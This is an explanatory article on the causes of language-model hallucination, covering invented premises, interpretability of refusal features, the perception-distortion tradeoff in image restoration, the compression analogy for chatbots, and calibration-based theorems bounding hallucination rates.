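Glitch tokens often produce implausible output, so these errors are more like a sixth finger in a generated image than an invented date. They are also easier to fix. Developers can train the tokenizer on the same text as the model, or drop the faulty tokens. OpenAI's later tokenizers split SolidGoldMagikarp into several ordinary pieces.

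### Questions about things that do not exist

An invented premise consists of familiar words, so nothing in the spelling marks it as strange. Most written questions have true premises, and people usually accept them when answering. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to accept false premises too.

In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave six language models 300 short clinical cases, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The answers repeated or elaborated on the made-up detail 50 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. Adding a cautionary instruction lowered the average from 66 to 44 percent, while setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. The best model in the study was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

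A harmless example spread online in the autumn of 2025. Chatbots kept telling users that there was a seahorse emoji, though Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, had none. The programmer Theia Vogel asked several leading models many times whether one existed, and they answered yes practically every time. She then looked at the intermediate layers of an open model and found that it seemed to be combining "seahorse" with "emoji". The same kind of combination works well for the dolphin emoji, which exists, but no token matched the seahorse combination, so the model printed a similar emoji, such as a fish or a horse.

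### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles familiar and unfamiliar names. They mapped which of the model's features strengthen or suppress others. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

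When a user asks Claude a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. If the question is which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the features for known people and answers, so the "can't answer" features stay active and Claude replies that it has no record of him.

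To check that the known-answer features cause the behaviour, the team switched them on artificially while asking about Batkin. The model then answered that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference. The team asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. The team thinks Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model gave a plausible guess even though it could not recall what he had written.

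This evidence comes from a few prompts to one model. The team traced the features in a simplified replacement for Claude, and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But Javier Ferrando and colleagues had found similar features in 2024 in Google's open Gemma 2 models. Some responded to known films, cities, songs and athletes, and others to unknown ones. Strengthening or weakening these features changed whether the model refused to answer. The features came from the base model but also affected the chat version, which suggests that post-training linked refusal to a distinction the model had already learned in pretraining.

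A familiar name is only a rough guide to whether the model has learned a particular fact about that person. If this account is right, a model is more likely to hallucinate when asked about an obscure detail of a famous person's life than when asked about someone who isn't in its training data.

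## Why can a more realistic output be a less faithful one?

In 2013 a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine. The original gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. Chiang (2023) writes in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* that the copy gave all three as 14.13. The wrong digits were sharp and readable. David Kriesel, a computer scientist who investigated the case, writes in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* that the mistake was noticed only because a large room had a smaller area on the copy than the room next to it.

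To save space, the machine cut each page into small image segments, stored one segment for each group that looked alike, and reused it across the page. Its matching was too loose, so a 6 could come back as an 8. In a table of costs, 65 became 85, and people noticed because such tables normally list figures in ascending order. The software bug was eight years old and affected a range of models that had sold in the hundreds of thousands. Xerox began releasing patches that August, and in March 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2, the file format the machine used, for archiving. Kriesel does not blame the format. It also has a lossless mode, which stores the difference between each original segment and its substitute, and Xerox seems to have left that step out.

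A blurred copy would have sent the builders back to the original plan, but this one gave them no reason to check.

### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Researchers call a task *restoration* when a true original exists but the program receives only a degraded version of it. Examples include enlarging a small photo, removing noise and unpacking a compressed file. Faithfulness here resembles reproduction accuracy, except that the original need not be in the training data.

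*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) separates two ways of judging a restored image. *Distortion* is the average dissimilarity between the original X and the restored image X̂, written E[Δ(X, X̂)]. Δ can be any measure that is never negative and is zero for identical images, such as the squared difference between pixels. *Perceptual quality* is judged without the original and depends on d(p_X, p_X̂), the distance between the distributions of real and restored images, where smaller is better. If the two distributions match, even an ideal observer can only guess whether an image is real. A program that returned random real photographs regardless of its input would have perfect perceptual quality but very high distortion.

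Their theorem concerns the best realism a program can reach if its distortion may not exceed D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

P(D) never rises as D grows, and it is convex for nearly all the usual distances between distributions. A program on this curve can improve its realism only by accepting more distortion, and can reduce distortion only by giving up realism. Where the curve is convex, the last small gains in realism require the largest increases in distortion, and vice versa. The tradeoff exists for every distortion measure, though a better measure may make it milder.

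The smallest example is a single lost pixel that was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), with nothing nearby to indicate which. The last column below shows how often an ideal observer can tell a restored pixel from a real one.

| Answer | Mean squared error | Observer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always grey (0.5) | 0.25 | 100% |
| Grey half the time, otherwise black or white at random | 0.375 | 75% |
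| Black or white at random | 0.50 | 50% |

Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A model that outputs grey (0.5) is always off by 0.5, but no real pixel is grey. A model that picks black or white at random produces a realistic pixel, but it is completely wrong half the time, so its average squared error is twice as high.

Sampling a pixel doubles the expected squared error of guessing the average, whatever the odds. The sampled pixel and the true one are independent draws from the same distribution, so the variance of both adds to the error. The average is fixed, so only the true pixel's variance counts. If the pixel were black 90 percent of the time, the error would be 0.09 for the average and 0.18 for the sample. Blau and Michaeli prove in general that drawing at random from the originals that fit the degraded image gives perfect realism with exactly twice the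 lowest possible squared error.

Perfect realism sometimes adds less error than sampling does. Suppose brightness values follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and noise with the same variance is added to them. The best guess is half the noisy value, with an error of 0.5, but these guesses vary too little to look real. Multiplying the noisy value by 0.71 instead restores the right spread and gives an error of only 0.59, compared with 1.0 for sampling.

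Choosing the single most likely original avoids grey pixels but fails in another way, much as choosing the most likely text does. Blau and Michaeli mixed 54,000 handwritten digits with 5,400 blank images and added noise. Only one image in eleven was blank, but the blanks were all identical, so a blank was far more likely than any particular image of a digit. As the noise increased, the most likely guess was more often a blank image.

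They also compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs fourfold, using six distortion measures. None of the programs combined the lowest distortion with the best realism. The most realistic ones had a root-mean-square error nearly 1.4 times that of the most accurate. Their squared error was therefore about twice as large, which is the same ratio that sampling would give.

### Why realism doubles the uncertainty

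Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, study how widely the errors spread instead of how large they are. They measure the spread by entropy power:

N = exp(2h/d) / (2πe)

Here h is the entropy and d is the number of values in the image. For a single value that follows a bell curve, N is the variance. The *inherent uncertainty* of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original once the degraded image is known. This uncertainty is zero if the degraded image determines the original.

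They prove that if realism is perfect, the uncertainty in the restoration error is at least twice this inherent uncertainty. Their definition of realism is stricter than the earlier one: for each degraded image, the program's outputs must follow the same distribution as the originals that could have produced it, so the program has to sample. Its error is then the difference between two independent draws from that distribution, and the entropy power of the difference is at least the sum of the draws' entropy powers, which is twice that of one draw. For bell curves it is exactly twice. This "at least" is consistent with Blau and Michaeli's "at most", because Blau and Michaeli require only that the restored images look real as a collection. Multiplying noisy values by 0.71 meets that condition but not the stricter one, since it always returns the same answer for the same noisy value.

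Cohen and colleagues then tested 16 upscaling methods, from simple interpolation to diffusion models, on photographs from the standard BSD100 set that had been shrunk to a quarter of their width and height. They rated realism with three automatic quality scores. No method had both low uncertainty and high quality, and among the best methods, small gains in quality came with large rises in uncertainty. They saw the same trend when diffusion models filled in missing parts of images, although uncertainty there varied by only about 3 percent across the settings they tried.

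The experiments are weaker evidence than the proof. Nobody can measure the entropy of whole images accurately, so the team calculated an upper bound from how the errors vary together. The bound tracked the mean squared error closely, but this is partly expected because both are calculated from the same errors. Entropy power also isn't a count of hallucinations, so a program that shifts the grain in a wooden table and one that invents a scar on a face could get similar scores.

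### Photographs, scans and very small files

*Hallucination Score* (2025) found that leading programs for enlarging photographs often hallucinate, or invent details, and that the usual measures often miss it. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested those measures against human judgment in *VHA*. They shrank 90 photographs from 512 to 128 pixels a side and had six generative programs enlarge them again. Two hundred people compared the 540 results with the originals and rated the hallucination in each from 1 to 5, ignoring differences only in sharpness or noise.

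MUSIQ, a common score for how good a picture looks, had a rank correlation of −0.01 with these ratings, so it was no help in finding invented details. PSNR, which is based on squared pixel error, was only slightly better at 0.16. In one example, it gave the higher score to a version in which a building had turned into a rock formation. The best of the 12 standard measures reached 0.28. The team's own method reached 0.62. It has a vision-language model write questions and answers about each picture, then checks whether the other picture supports the same answers. Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff would apply to a measure like this too, but the limit of twice the error applies only to squared error.

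In medical images, an invented detail can look like real anatomy. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), all of the US Food and Drug Administration, used a neural network to sharpen CT scans that they had reduced fourfold. The network split one continuous loop of bowel into two and added a plaque-like structure that the patient did not have. It also turned fat into something that looked like air, which radiologists train to look for even in small amounts. These errors became clear only in comparison with the original scan.

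The team's method compares small patches of the restored and original images and flags those that differ too much in medium-sized detail. On four brain MRI scans, it gave these results:

| Share of the scan data used | Method | Patches flagged, of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Standard | 2 |
| Half | Standard | 22 |
| A third | Standard | 60 |
| A third | Neural network | 43 |

The network's picture looked as good as the original, yet more than a fifth of the patches failed the check. Still, it did better than the standard method with the same data. The CT results go further in this direction: simple interpolation, which produces a blur, had 37 percent of its patches flagged, compared with 4 percent for the network. The method counts lost detail as hallucination, so it is hard on blur. But the network was also more accurate by squared pixel error. A poor method can gain realism and accuracy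 together, because the tradeoff binds only near the curve. (The sample was small: one patient for the CT test, and children's brains for an MRI network that had trained on adults.)

Compression shows this most clearly because researchers can decide exactly how much of the original to keep. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended their idea to cover the number of bits, distortion and realism. With very few bits, a generative decoder has to make up most of the picture. *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) reports that at 0.01 bits per pixel or less, such decoders produce highly realistic images that score well below ordinary JPEG files on PSNR.

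In *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compressed 30,000 photographs, each 256 pixels square, to extremely small files. They had a vision-language model score the results from 0 to 100. As the files shrank, the score for recognisable content stayed between 86.7 and 87.2, and the score for natural appearance between 69.2 and 70.7, but the score for agreement with the original fell from 61.5 to 17.2.

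At the extreme, they stored a photograph in 16 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of its uncompressed size. Sixteen bits can distinguish only 65,536 messages, so vast numbers of photographs must share each one. The decoder, which would simply be an image generator if given no bits, still produced a natural-looking scene of roughly the right kind, but different random noise could change which objects were in it.

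The compression program needed special training to keep its output realistic as it became less faithful. Other compression programs that the team pushed below their normal range produced deformed objects, so their output became both less realistic and less faithful.

### Is a chatbot a blurry JPEG?

Chiang, a science fiction writer, used the Xerox case to explain chatbots. He describes someone who is about to lose the internet forever and wants to keep a copy of the web on a server with 1 percent of the space it needs. They write a program that stores statistical regularities in the text instead of the words. They can no longer search for an exact quotation, but they can ask questions and get the gist. Chiang argues that ChatGPT is much like this copy, and that its hallucinations are compression artifacts. Like the wrong room areas in the Xerox case, they can be noticed only by checking the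 original. He says that if 99 percent of the text is gone, we should expect much of the reconstruction to be made up.

Chiang compares the process to the way an image program fills in a lost pixel by averaging its neighbours. Averaging produces the grey pixel, but a chatbot's invented date is more like the random black or white one. Chiang partly acknowledges this when he writes that the blurriness does not make the picture look less sharp. The copier is therefore a better comparison than the JPEG in his title.

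The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow replied a week later, in Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). He argues that a JPEG file is meant to recreate one particular picture, but a chatbot doesn't need to recreate any particular article. There are many good ways to write a Wikipedia entry on a given topic, some better than the existing one, which we can think of as a random pick from them. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water to make orange juice concentrate, and generation adds new randomness back.

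Fortnow states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text x. Instead of x itself, a program p can describe a set of m texts that includes x, and log m further bits then pick x out of the set. He looks for the smallest p for which the two parts add up to no more than the direct description:

|p| + log m ≈ K(x)

Suppose the shortest description of an article is 10,000 bits long, of which 3,000 describe a set of articles and 7,000 select this one from the set. A generator could keep the 3,000 bits, replace the other 7,000 with random bits, and produce another member of the set. No algorithm can find the ideal program for describing the set in every case, and a usable program must also run fast, so Fortnow expects real models to make mistakes.

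Fortnow's account suits a letter of condolence, which has no original to match. It works less well for a person's date of birth. The date can't be derived from anything else, so in the formula it is no different from an arbitrary choice of adjective. The smallest p would leave it out, and the coin flips would supply another plausible date. Fortnow's ideal chatbot avoids this because its set contains only articles that explain the topic well, but that standard comes from the reader, not the compression. A commenter on his post defended Chiang on similar grounds, saying that the "original picture" could be the knowledge in the training data rather than its exact words.

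For isolated facts like birth dates, there is now a mathematical case for Chiang's view. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a model that has seen a list of random facts and must rate how likely each claim is to be on it. The model has limited memory, and false claims vastly outnumber true ones. They prove that the best strategy under the usual log loss is to give the same high confidence to every fact and to a fraction q of the false claims, rather than to forget some facts or be unsure about all of them. This strategy needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact.

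With 10 bits per fact, q is about one in a thousand. If the facts are 10,000 valid 13-digit serial numbers, about ten billion of the ten trillion possible numbers will be invalid but look just as valid. A confidence threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject the valid ones. Small networks that Guo and Li trained on random strings gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones, and so did a language model with 2 billion parameters after further training on serial numbers and book numbers.

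Compression cannot explain every false answer. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) distinguish facts that a model saw but stored badly from facts it never saw. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and training covered 800 of them. Storing each answer exactly takes 3.32 bits. A model with less memory than that per answer will get some of the 800 wrong, which is the kind of error Chiang describes. A model with unlimited memory will get all 800 right, but it can only guess at the other 200 and will miss 90 percent of them, for an overall error of 18 percent. Their tests on language models used made-up facts, and they call compression a separate cause of hallucination, not a complete theory.

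Chiang's analogy has other limits. He wrote that you will never find an exact sequence of words in such a model, but Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel. He also wrote that the analogy would stop applying once models produced text as good as their training text, and good enough to train new models. Developers now train models on other models' output, but the results are mixed, as the loops of OpenThinker3-1.5B showed.

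## Why does learning to predict text lead to false statements?

A model that stored every fact in its training text would still lack the facts that the text leaves out. It could avoid errors by abstaining whenever it lacks the answer. Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist now at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech found a reason why a model that has only been pretrained will guess instead. Pretraining favours calibrated models, and on some kinds of facts a calibrated model has to make things up.

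### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she predicts a 30 percent chance of rain, about 70 percent of the days when she predicts 70 percent, and so on. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful, because if it rains on a quarter of all days, she can predict 25 percent every day and be perfectly calibrated.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, extend calibration to generated text. They apply it to whole statements because a model can be calibrated on single tokens and still write mostly gibberish. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are an example. The new definition groups statements that the model generates with the same probability. The model is calibrated if, in every group, that probability equals the statements' average share of real text.

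Suppose a model can't tell four statements apart and generates each 25 percent of the time. In real text, the first accounts for 60 percent of their occurrences and the second for 40 percent. The other two never appear because they are false. The four shares average 25 percent, which matches the model's rate for each statement. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, yet half of what it generates is false.

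Miscalibration is the amount of probability that the model would have to move between statements to match these averages:

Mis(g, p) = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − g(y)|

Here g(y) is the model's probability for statement y, and p̄(y) is the average share of real text in y's group.

Base models do tend to be calibrated, at least on exams. Kalai and Vempala reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the base model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning the match was worse. (The chart concerns exam answers and not freely generated statements, which are much harder to check.)

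### Estimating what the training text leaves out

The next step is to estimate how much is missing from a model's training data. Alan Turing found a way to do this, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose that of ten birthday notices in a newspaper, four are about Ann, three are about Ben, and one each is about Cara, Dev and Eve. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next notice is about someone new as the share of notices about people who appear exactly once, which here is 3 out of 10.

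This works because a notice removed at random from the ten can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its subject is new only if none of the other nine mentions that person, which is true of Cara, Dev and Eve.

The estimate is very accurate for large samples, whatever the distribution. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) proves that, with 100 million samples, the estimate is within about 0.06 percentage points of the truth with 99 percent probability.

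Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears exactly once in the training text a monofact, and later work calls it a singleton. A model may still get a singleton right, for example by remembering Cara's birthday perfectly after one notice. Singletons matter because they are used to estimate how many people like Cara the training text missed altogether. The estimate is the number of singletons divided by the number of notices, not by the number of people. In the example, three of the five people are singletons, but there are ten notices, so the estimate is 30 percent.

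### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala's main example is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a certain place last Tuesday. They call such a fact arbitrary because nobody can work it out from other facts. People will keep writing posts like this, so a good predictor should expect more of them, and a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working correctly. But if the same model writes a post from scratch, it has to fill in a person, a dish, a place and a day, and nearly every combination is false.

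Their theorem makes this exact. With at least 99 percent probability over the choice of training data, any learning algorithm produces a model for which

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. False lunches vastly outnumber true ones, so the third term is close to zero, and the last is tiny for a large training set. If half of all lunch posts appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports.

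The reason is the same as in the example with four statements. Some of the facts in real text do not appear in the model's training data. The model cannot distinguish these facts from many falsehoods, so any group of statements that includes the facts also includes many falsehoods. A calibrated model must produce statements from the whole group as often as they appear in real text, and most of the ones it produces will be false.

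The theorem assumes an ideal world in which each document contains at most one fact and all of them are true. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected share of real text, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity. Someone who eats the same lunch every day breaks this assumption, because a model can learn the habit and make fewer errors.

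The bound depends heavily on the assumption about unseen statements' shares of real text. Kalai and Vempala also prove a version without this assumption, in which the third term is multiplied by the number of documents. With 100 million documents, that version can rule out a hallucination rate of zero only if falsehoods outnumber facts by more than 30 billion to one. They note this limitation and offer an intermediate version that allows some unseen statements to be more likely than others, up to a limited factor.

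The original bound is also weak for birthdays. Each correct date has only 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is uninformative unless more than 82 percent of the notices are singletons.

### Generating text is harder than judging it

Kalai and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result that covers birthdays, questions from users, and models that can abstain. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature. The central idea is that anything that can write valid text can also be used to recognise it, so a model that recognises valid text poorly must also write it poorly.

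They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text is entirely valid. The model's error rate, err, is the share of its output that falls in E. They then set up an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from real text and are valid, and half are errors picked at random from E. To make the language model take the test, they count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of items it gets wrong is err_iiv. The theorem is:

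err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The correction δ is a simple measure of miscalibration, equal to the difference between how often the model's output is above the threshold and how often real text is.

For example, when a birthday never appeared in the training data, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. Since true items make up half the test, its error rate on the test is 50 percent. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73 percent, when generating dates. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.73 percent.

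The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately. The first is accepting a false text. The test presents that text with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation errors as to the test errors.

Now suppose the model rejects some true texts, which make up 20 percent of real text and so 10 percent of the test. If δ is zero, the model's own output must also fall below the threshold 20 percent of the time. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. Valid texts can therefore account for very little of this output, and the rest must be errors.

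The proof does not depend on the model writing one word at a time. A document's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so learning to predict the next token is statistically the same task as learning the distribution of whole documents. On this analysis, a model that produced entire paragraphs at once would also hallucinate if it fitted the same distribution equally well, although popular accounts blame hallucination on next-word prediction.

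### Why training keeps a model calibrated

A model can avoid all errors if δ is large. Suppose a model only copies its training documents, and 20 percent of real text consists of facts missing from those documents. The model never produces these facts, so it rejects them on the test, and twice its test error is 20 percent. But all of its output lies above the threshold, compared with 80 percent of real text, so δ is also 20 percent. The two cancel, and the theorem permits an error rate of zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" can also avoid errors because its δ is large, since that answer is far less common in real text.

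Pretraining works against both. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text above the threshold by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. If T is the set of texts above the threshold, p̂ the model's distribution and p the real one, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at s = 1 is

p̂(T) − p(T)

and the size of this number is δ. Unless δ is zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

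For example, a cautious model might put 90 percent of its probability above the threshold when only 80 percent of real text belongs there. Moving the extra 10 percentage points to texts it has never seen would lower its loss by 0.044 nats per text. Most of those texts would be false, but the loss includes no penalty for that. It would fall only because the true ones among them became more probable.

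This argument requires a model flexible enough to make the adjustment. It also concerns the loss on new text, because the copier would have the lowest loss on the training documents. A small δ is a weak condition, since even a model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero. The theorem requires only a small δ, so it applies to both good and bad predictors.

### The bound in numbers

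For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues can replace the test error with something countable. They assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training data contain N question-and-answer pairs, and some of the answers may be abstentions. With at least 99 percent probability, any algorithm produces a model for which

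err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training pairs whose question gets an actual answer exactly once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Suppose there are 100 million training pairs about birthdays, 20 percent of them are singletons, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. Subtracting both from 0.200 gives about 0.18, so the model answers at least about 18 percent of questions falsely.

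| Training pairs | Singletons | δ | Error rate is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | 0 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 20% | 0 | 19.3% |
| 1 million | 20% | 0 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 20% | 0.10 | 8.0% |
| 100 million | 1% | 0 | no limit |

The figure for 1 million pairs is smaller because the proof guarantees less when the sample is small. It doesn't mean that less data leads to fewer errors.

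Kalai and colleagues also prove that the errors need not be much more frequent than this. Some algorithm produces a perfectly calibrated model for which, again with at least 99 percent probability,

err ≤ sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

or about 20.1 percent in the same example. The algorithm is very simple. It memorizes every answer in the training data. When it gets a question it has never seen answered, it abstains as often as real text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. It has a perfect memory and never garbles a fact, and it still makes errors on about a fifth of questions. So the 18 percent has nothing to do with a poor network or too little computing power.

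The same algorithm shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. If people writing real text answer a certain kind of question 70 percent of the time and abstain 30 percent of the time, a calibrated model will also answer 70 percent of the time, even when it lacks the answer. It matches how often people abstain, but its answers can still be false because the people who answered had information that it lacks.

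More data helps only if the singleton rate falls. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows, because new rare items keep arriving. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can distort the count because a fact that appeared in five copies of a page may become a singleton.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that if a model is well enough calibrated, simple counts from its training data can be used to estimate its hallucination rate. In practice, this requires a way to decide when two sentences state the same fact.

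### Errors with other causes

The bound for arbitrary facts doesn't apply when a fact appears repeatedly. If the singleton rate is zero, the formula gives no lower limit on errors, and language models indeed rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Some birthdays and dates of death, such as those of celebrities, appear in thousands of places, while others may appear only in an obituary. Errors are also not statistically inevitable for facts that follow rules, such as which of two numbers is larger.

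The singleton rate has most trouble explaining invented references. Scholars and publishers want attention, so a paper's title usually appears on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies. The rate should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the parameters have to store much more than titles. In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to a poor model, because a neural network is less reliable than a plain database of titles built from the same training text. If they are right, letting the model look references up should help even when the database contains nothing beyond that text. Guo and Li showed that a shortage of memory can produce confident errors about random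 facts. In their small networks, the learned probabilities came within about 12 percent of the theoretical minimum for memory use.

A model can also be poor because of the way it represents text. For example, "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", while the same sentence beginning with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model predicts from only the last two words, "out of", so it must give the same probabilities in both cases, and it will be wrong at least half the time if the two sentences are equally common. More training text would not change this. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a similar problem, because the model receives tokens rather than letters.

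Some questions have answers that are too hard to compute. If a user gives a model an encrypted message and asks for the contents, the question may be clear and the answer exists, but if the encryption is sound, no feasible amount of computation will find it. Kalai and colleagues show that their theorem covers this case too. A calibrated model that answers such questions as often as its training text does will get most of them wrong.

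Real training text also contains falsehoods, and base models repeat them. The theorems leave this out on purpose, to show that errors would arise even without it. Post-training reduces some errors of this kind, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. (Prompts unlike anything in the training data are a further cause.)

These causes need different remedies. Better tokenization or step-by-step reasoning helps with errors about letters, and cleaner data helps with misconceptions. None of these remedies helps with a birthday missing from the training data, so the model must either look it up or abstain.

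Kalai and Vempala add that there is no statistical reason why models must make errors in summaries and translations, although they do. If a user supplies the source document, the model or another program can check the output against it and discard anything unsupported.

### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucinations become more common as the singleton rate rises. They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more than others to control the singleton rate, trained each model on 10,000 statements, and had it generate 10,000 more.

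As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 percent. The hallucination rate could stay well below the singleton rate without violating the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. The experiment is stronger evidence for the direction of the relationship than for its size. Miao and Kearns say they used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it, since the exact proportions varied with the model and the data.

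Some of the bigram models' errors also came from their limited context. When such a model generates the year, it has access to the genre but no longer to the film, so it can combine parts of several true statements into a false one. In the theory, these errors belong with those of trigram models, not with errors about birthdays. Miao and Kearns report that models with more context hallucinated less, though the overall pattern stayed the same.

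The researchers then made some models miscalibrated on purpose. If the theory is right, a model that is overconfident about what it has seen can make fewer errors. They gave extra weight to a small part of the training data while keeping the singleton rate fixed. Extra weight on 312 statements, about 6 percent of the data, halved hallucinations in some cases. The effect disappeared when they gave every statement the same extra weight, because this restored the original relative frequencies.

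In a second set of experiments, they trained four existing language models further on 10,000 invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. For the small version of T5, a Google model, repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by roughly 40 percent. The model's accuracy when asked directly for a fact stayed about the same after the repetition, but would have kept improving slowly without it.

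The 40 percent figure does not apply to the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. In those models, repetition late in training increased hallucinations, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8 to 10 percent. Repetition at both the start and the end of training made no difference in any of the four models. These results can't be predicted from a lower bound, because miscalibration makes a lower error rate possible but can also leave a model confident in false statements.

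In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues write that this work "largely corroborates" their theory. That is fair for small models and neatly structured facts. The journal that published Miao and Kearns's study in February 2026 lists Kalai and Vempala as reviewers of the study, so the check was not fully independent. Testing the theory directly on a large base model would be difficult. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring calibration over facts may be infeasible when each fact can be worded in so many ways, and they expected the theory to be easier to test on made-up data.

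### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala write in the introduction to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that readers should not take their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable, although the title suggests it is. Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable, using a proof based on the theory of computation. Their proof treats both the model and the truth as functions that turn a question into an answer, and shows that for any computable model, there is some computable truth that the model gets wrong.

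Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample, a database combined with a calculator, abstains from answering any question outside its fixed range.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination. In the 2024 proof, it is any output that differs from the right answer, including "I don't know" when the question has an answer. Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. So it can be true both that no model can answer every question correctly and that a model can avoid saying anything false. Kalai and colleagues' definition is more useful to somebody deciding whether to trust an answer, since "I don't know" doesn't mislead them.

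Proving that errors must exist also does little to establish how often they occur, as Kalai and Vempala themselves note. Almost every language model gives every string some probability, so it will eventually produce a falsehood, but this hardly matters if it happens once in a billion answers. A later paper by Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues is titled *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

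Despite the rebuttal, *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), which cites Kalai and colleagues, defends a version of the inevitability claim for an open world, where a model keeps meeting situations that its training did not cover. This is a reasonable complaint about the theorems, which assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors where it fails. But a model doesn't have to give a false answer to an unfamiliar question if it can recognise that the question is unfamiliar and abstain, just as it can abstain when asked about an unrecorded birthday.

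Their framework makes other simplifications, which they acknowledge. It counts an output as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a long biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout. It sorts answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", with no natural category for hedged answers such as "sometime in autumn". And some answers are wrong only because the user meant something else, such as a landline rather than a mobile phone, which nobody could tell from the question and answer alone.

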